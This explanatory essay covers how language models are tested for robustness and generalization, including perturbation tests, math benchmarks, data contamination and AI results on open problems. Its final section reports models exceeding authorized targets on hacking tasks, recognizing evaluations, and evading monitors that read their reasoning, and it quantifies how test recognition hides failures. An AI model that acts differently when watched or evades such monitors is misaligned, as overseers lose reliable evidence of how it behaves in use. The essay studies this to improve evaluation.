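*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language systems one ability at a time. Its three types of test are shown here for a program that judges whether a tweet to an airline is positive, negative or neutral.

| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Replace "San Jose" with "Denver" | Same sentiment | Robustness |
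| Directional | Add "You are lame." | Sentiment doesn't become more positive | Depends on the change |
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | Generalization |

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic, meaning that they compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the input, so they work on unlabelled tweets. Some directional tests also supply a new label. For example, if two questions about the population of England mean the same thing, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them changes the pair's label to "different meaning". This is similar to changing a relevant feature in an image.

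Minimum functionality tests need labels, which usually come from templates. A tester can write one sentence, such as "I didn't love the food", and list alternatives for the negation, the verb and the noun. Five negations, ten positive verbs and 20 nouns give 1,000 sentences, all labeled negative.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of test cases each failed.

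| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
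| Functionality: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The last two rows are the most striking because BERT and RoBERTa had correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences containing a negation. An ordinary test set can include many negations but too few of the kinds that models misclassify. But a 100% failure rate on a template counts one fault hundreds of times, and it doesn't estimate how often the service misreads real tweets.

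The method also helps people think of tests. In a two-hour experiment with 18 practitioners, those with the full set of prompts and templates found an average of 6.2 significant faults in a paraphrase detector, while those working unaided found 2.2.

### Combined edits to questions and code

CheckList mostly applies one kind of edit at a time. *TESTNAV* searches for combinations of perturbations that do a lot of damage while keeping inputs close to the originals, with experiments on text and code as well as images. For text, the researchers used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The model was right on 91.2% of 1,000 unaltered pairs. The researchers replaced words with synonyms and changed spelling, contractions and punctuation, making up to five edits of each kind.

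In one robustness test, CodeGen-2B-mono, a small model from 2022, wrote code for short programming tasks from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. The prompts contained added typing errors, random capitals, stray spaces and blank lines. A task counted as solved only if the model solved all five randomly altered versions.

The table shows how many kinds of edit were combined in the best trade-offs. The chrF score measures similarity by the sequences of characters that texts share, and BERT-F1 measures it by comparing another network's representations of the words.

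| Task | Similarity measure | Best trade-offs | One kind of edit | Two kinds | Three or four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs | chrF | 13 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Question pairs | BERT-F1 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| HumanEval | chrF | 20 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| HumanEval | BERT-F1 | 17 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| MBPP | chrF | 24 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| MBPP | BERT-F1 | 30 | 7 | 12 | 11 |

Applying each kind of edit separately would have found less than a quarter of these trade-offs on any task. The search method was less successful than on images, finding the best trade-offs fastest in only one of the six comparisons. A simple greedy search was fastest in three and an ordinary genetic algorithm in two.

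Neither similarity score guarantees that the label still applies. One of CheckList's tests pairs "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" with "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" The two questions share nearly all their characters, but they aren't paraphrases.

The study tested older models and doesn't show how typing errors affect current ones, which solve far more programming tasks. CodeGen solved only 38 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (23.2%) before any edits, so every loss measured on HumanEval comes from those 38.

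### The same sum with different numbers

Mathematics is convenient for comparing the two goals because a program can usually check the final answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. They generated 50 versions of each question, with new names, new numbers or both.

One question asks for the price of a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. If $p$ and $q$ are the two prices, $m$ is the minute at which the price changes and $t$ is the length of the call, the answer is

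$$pm + q(t - m)$$

A 60-minute call costs 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $31, and a 40-minute call costs $21. Changing a name keeps the seed's answer, as in any robustness test, but changing a number does not. The template calculates the new answer, so nobody has to solve the new version. This tests whether the model can still apply a method it has used successfully on a nearly identical question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions harder by adding clauses. For example, if the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the 60-minute call costs $24, and if bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18. Finally, they added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

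| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One more step | Two more steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, and it also made accuracy vary more from one set of 100 questions to the next. Three of the 25 models did better on average on the new versions, and GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points, although Mirzadeh and colleagues say that all the models did worse. Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini gained only 0.6 and 1.5 points, but Llama3-8b rose from 61% to 74.6%. That jump may be a reporting error, because its instruction-trained variant also scored 74.6%.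 Several other models have exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-trained variants, so the 25 results aren't fully independent.

The statistical evidence for the smaller drops is disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their result is not statistically significant if that uncertainty is included. A simpler check is to compare the original score with the spread of the 50 new ones. The original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the new average for Gemma2-9b-it, which is hard to explain by chance, but almost exactly at the average for GPT-4o.

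The irrelevant clauses give much stronger evidence, and adding them is a robustness test in the strict sense. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Some of the added clauses might mislead people too. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably assume it matters. Having people answer these questions would show how much of the drop comes from the wording rather than the models.

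### Newly written problems

GSM-Symbolic's questions are all adapted from published ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) instead uses new problems that people wrote without help from any language model. These problems form GSM1k, the mathematics counterpart of the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

As with the ImageNet photographs, lower scores on harder new questions could be mistaken for a failure to generalize, so the team tried to match the difficulty of the two sets. Writers received three GSM8K problems as examples and a target number of solution steps. Of the 2,108 problems they wrote, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The researchers then dropped some with large answers, leaving 1,205.

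People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so the new ones were no harder. Two models older than GSM8K, which couldn't have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model with 80% accuracy, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between two sets of this size, so chance could explain a drop of one or two points but not one of eight. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in GSM1k in almost every size and version, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

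Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost six points on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the problems. The gap shows that its old score was inflated, but it doesn't show that the model had only memorized answers.

### Edits that break the method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of editing the same seed problem. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students edit each one twice. The first edit keeps the solution method, while the second changes the text about as little but makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating the original one.

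One seed problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting in consecutive seats. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ ways to choose them and ten sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. If there were twelve people instead of ten, the same method would give 12/220 = 3/55.

In the method-breaking edit, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. Because order now matters, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose the presenters. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 of the 720 ways fit and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

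| Model | Original | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The middle column is close to a robustness test. The last column is a generalization test because the model has to find a new method, even though each problem is based on a known one. o1-mini was completely stable in the middle column but lost about 16 points in the last.

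That loss may occur because the model applied the old method without checking that it still worked, or because the new problem is harder. Huang and colleagues asked for edits that require deeper understanding, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that these edits make the problems more complex. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, on problems the model had solved in an easier version. Of these errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to remembered methods.

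If the 40% is right, remembered methods account for about eight points of o1-mini's lost accuracy, or half the loss. But the 40% comes from eight of 20 answers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, and the two models may not differ at all. A better comparison would include new problems of equal difficulty that don't resemble any familiar one. If models did better on those, the resemblance would explain the difference.

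### Answers that change by themselves

Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the round-table question 20 times, it was right half the time. This complicates robustness testing. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is

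$$2p(1-p)$$

If a language model answers a question correctly with probability $p = 0.5$, two independent runs of the same prompt will give one right and one wrong answer half the time. With $p = 0.95$, this still happens 9.5% of the time. A tester who asks the original question once and a reworded version once would count these differences as robustness failures. Testers can account for this by running each version many times and comparing the shares of right answers, or at least by measuring how often answers change when the prompt does not.

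The grading program can also introduce errors. In the GSM1k study, it took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it marked some correct replies wrong because of their format. Zhang and colleagues checked a selection of models by hand and found that this didn't change their conclusions much. Huang and colleagues used a program that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

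### How old are these results?

The mathematics scores above come from models from 2024 or early 2025, and mathematical ability has improved greatly since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Even Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results fit poorly with their suggestion that the language models of 2024 weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning, since o1-preview scored 94% on problems with two extra steps. Later models have overtaken o1-preview.

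A high score on hard problems doesn't directly measure how an irrelevant clause affects performance on easy ones, though it would be surprising if a model that solves research problems failed at grade-school sums because the numbers changed. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, so a tester could easily generate new versions of the questions for a current model. But the model may have trained on questions from the same public templates, so a good score would be weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024.

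### Has the model seen the problem before?

To count a problem as new, a tester needs to know what is in the training data. This is hard for large models, even for their developers. Developers commonly remove any training text that shares a long run of words with a known test, but this can miss a translated or thoroughly reworded copy. Other developers compare texts by meaning, which requires deciding how similar is too similar. Outsiders usually can't do either, because developers don't publish the data.

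Some indirect evidence is available for models that report the probability of each word. For a text with words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, the model's log-likelihood is

$$\log p(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

A model tends to assign an unusually high probability to a passage it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some models had partly memorized the questions, but it leaves much of the variation in the drops unexplained.

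A difference in accuracy between the original training and test questions can be another sign. In Huang and colleagues' study, MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% of those from its test set. After edits that kept the solution method the same, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so the advantage on training problems disappeared.

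Writing new problems and keeping them secret is the most direct solution, but it doesn't last. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k's questions to the companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back some extra problems in case they did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Later models may therefore have trained on GSM1k.

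Keeping test questions secret doesn't make their content new. A freshly written question about the price of shares may need the same steps as thousands of questions on the web. GSM1k tests the mildest form of generalization, to more problems of a familiar kind. A problem that nobody has solved offers a stronger guarantee that the content is new.

### Problems without a published answer

If nobody knows the answer to a question, the model can't have memorized it. Such questions make good generalization tests as long as someone can check the answer, and in mathematics checking is often much easier than solving. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a list of open problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns that contains only the numbers 1 and −1 and satisfies

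$$HH^{\mathsf{T}} = 668\,I$$

This means any two different rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody knew of such a grid when Epoch AI listed the problem, but a computer can check a candidate almost immediately.

The usual checker for proofs is Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The formal statement may still differ from the original question, so a person has to compare the two.

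A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which ones remain open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier without being recorded on the site. A model that appears to solve one of these problems may be recalling a forgotten paper. Even when no solution exists, the training data may contain partial results and useful methods, which a human mathematician could also draw on.

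Models have solved many problems that were certainly open. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

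This settles whether AI systems can produce mathematics that isn't in their training data. It doesn't give a success rate, because the 32 is a share of famous problems, not of attempts, and nobody has published how often models tried the other 68. Some of the solutions also involved a lot of human help. When OpenAI announced ten advances in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had paid to run the model on without success. In August, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

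In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, this later release did include statistics on attempted problems, which are needed to calculate a success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of attempts at about 4,000.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 attempts |
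|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete proof checked in Lean | about 156 | 4% |

The last row is a lower limit rather than a stricter estimate, because a proof without a Lean version may still be correct. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The 9% rate applies to the problems OpenAI chose and the computing it used, which averaged about three hours per result by the standard of its most expensive ChatGPT plan. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% for an earlier announcement, but OpenAI may have started with a more promising list of problems then, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse.

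Failed attempts are weak evidence that models can't solve a problem. According to the August comment, OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success. Three months later, another company's model had helped prove the hypothesis.

An open problem works only once as a test of this kind, because the published proof can enter the training data of every later model.

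### When a model recognizes a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. This assumption is fairly safe for most mathematics problems, because being tested doesn't enable a model to produce a correct proof that it otherwise couldn't. It is much less safe for tests of conduct, such as whether a model exceeds its permissions or admits that it has failed. For example, OpenAI reports that on a difficult or impossible hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results alone don't show whether the newer model is better behaved or better at recognizing this kind of situation as a test.

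OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Testers often look for such signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The system card also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read this reasoning, so a lack of visible signs is becoming less reassuring.

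A small calculation shows how much recognition can distort a result. Let $a$ be the share of prompts that a model takes for tests, $f_1$ its failure rate on those prompts and $f_0$ its failure rate on the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. If it classifies 80% of test prompts as tests, its failure rate on the test is 1.08%. If it classifies only 1% of real prompts as tests, its failure rate in use is 4.95%, more than four times as high. Testing on more prompts of the same kind would make the 1.08% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the failure rate in use.

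One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Real requests are harder for a model to recognize as tests than invented ones, and they are also closer to a random sample of the tasks it will face. But the work of OpenAI's own staff may differ from that of its customers. The model can also detect the simulation, for instance if a simulated file system responds differently from a real one.

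A tester can also treat a model's recognition that it is being tested as a robustness problem. Signs of a test are what image research calls a spurious feature, because they may change the model's behavior but shouldn't. The tester could give the model the same task twice, once with the usual signs, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and once with realistic details instead. If the model's behavior differs more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the test results can't be used to predict its behavior in real use.
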